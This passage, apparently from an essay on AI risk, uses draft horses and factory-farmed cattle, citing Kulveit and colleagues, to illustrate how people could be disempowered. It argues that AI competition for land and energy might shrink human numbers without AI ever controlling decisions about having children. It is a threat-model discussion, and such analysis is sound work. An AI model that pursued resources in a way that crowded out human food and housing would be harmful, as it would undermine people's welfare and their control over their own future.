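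Farmers decided how many draft horses there would be. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate absolute disempowerment with cattle in an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. People are in a much stronger position because they mostly decide for themselves whether to have children. But AI could affect how many people there are without taking over that decision. If competition for land and energy made food and housing too expensive, families would have fewer children and more of them might die.
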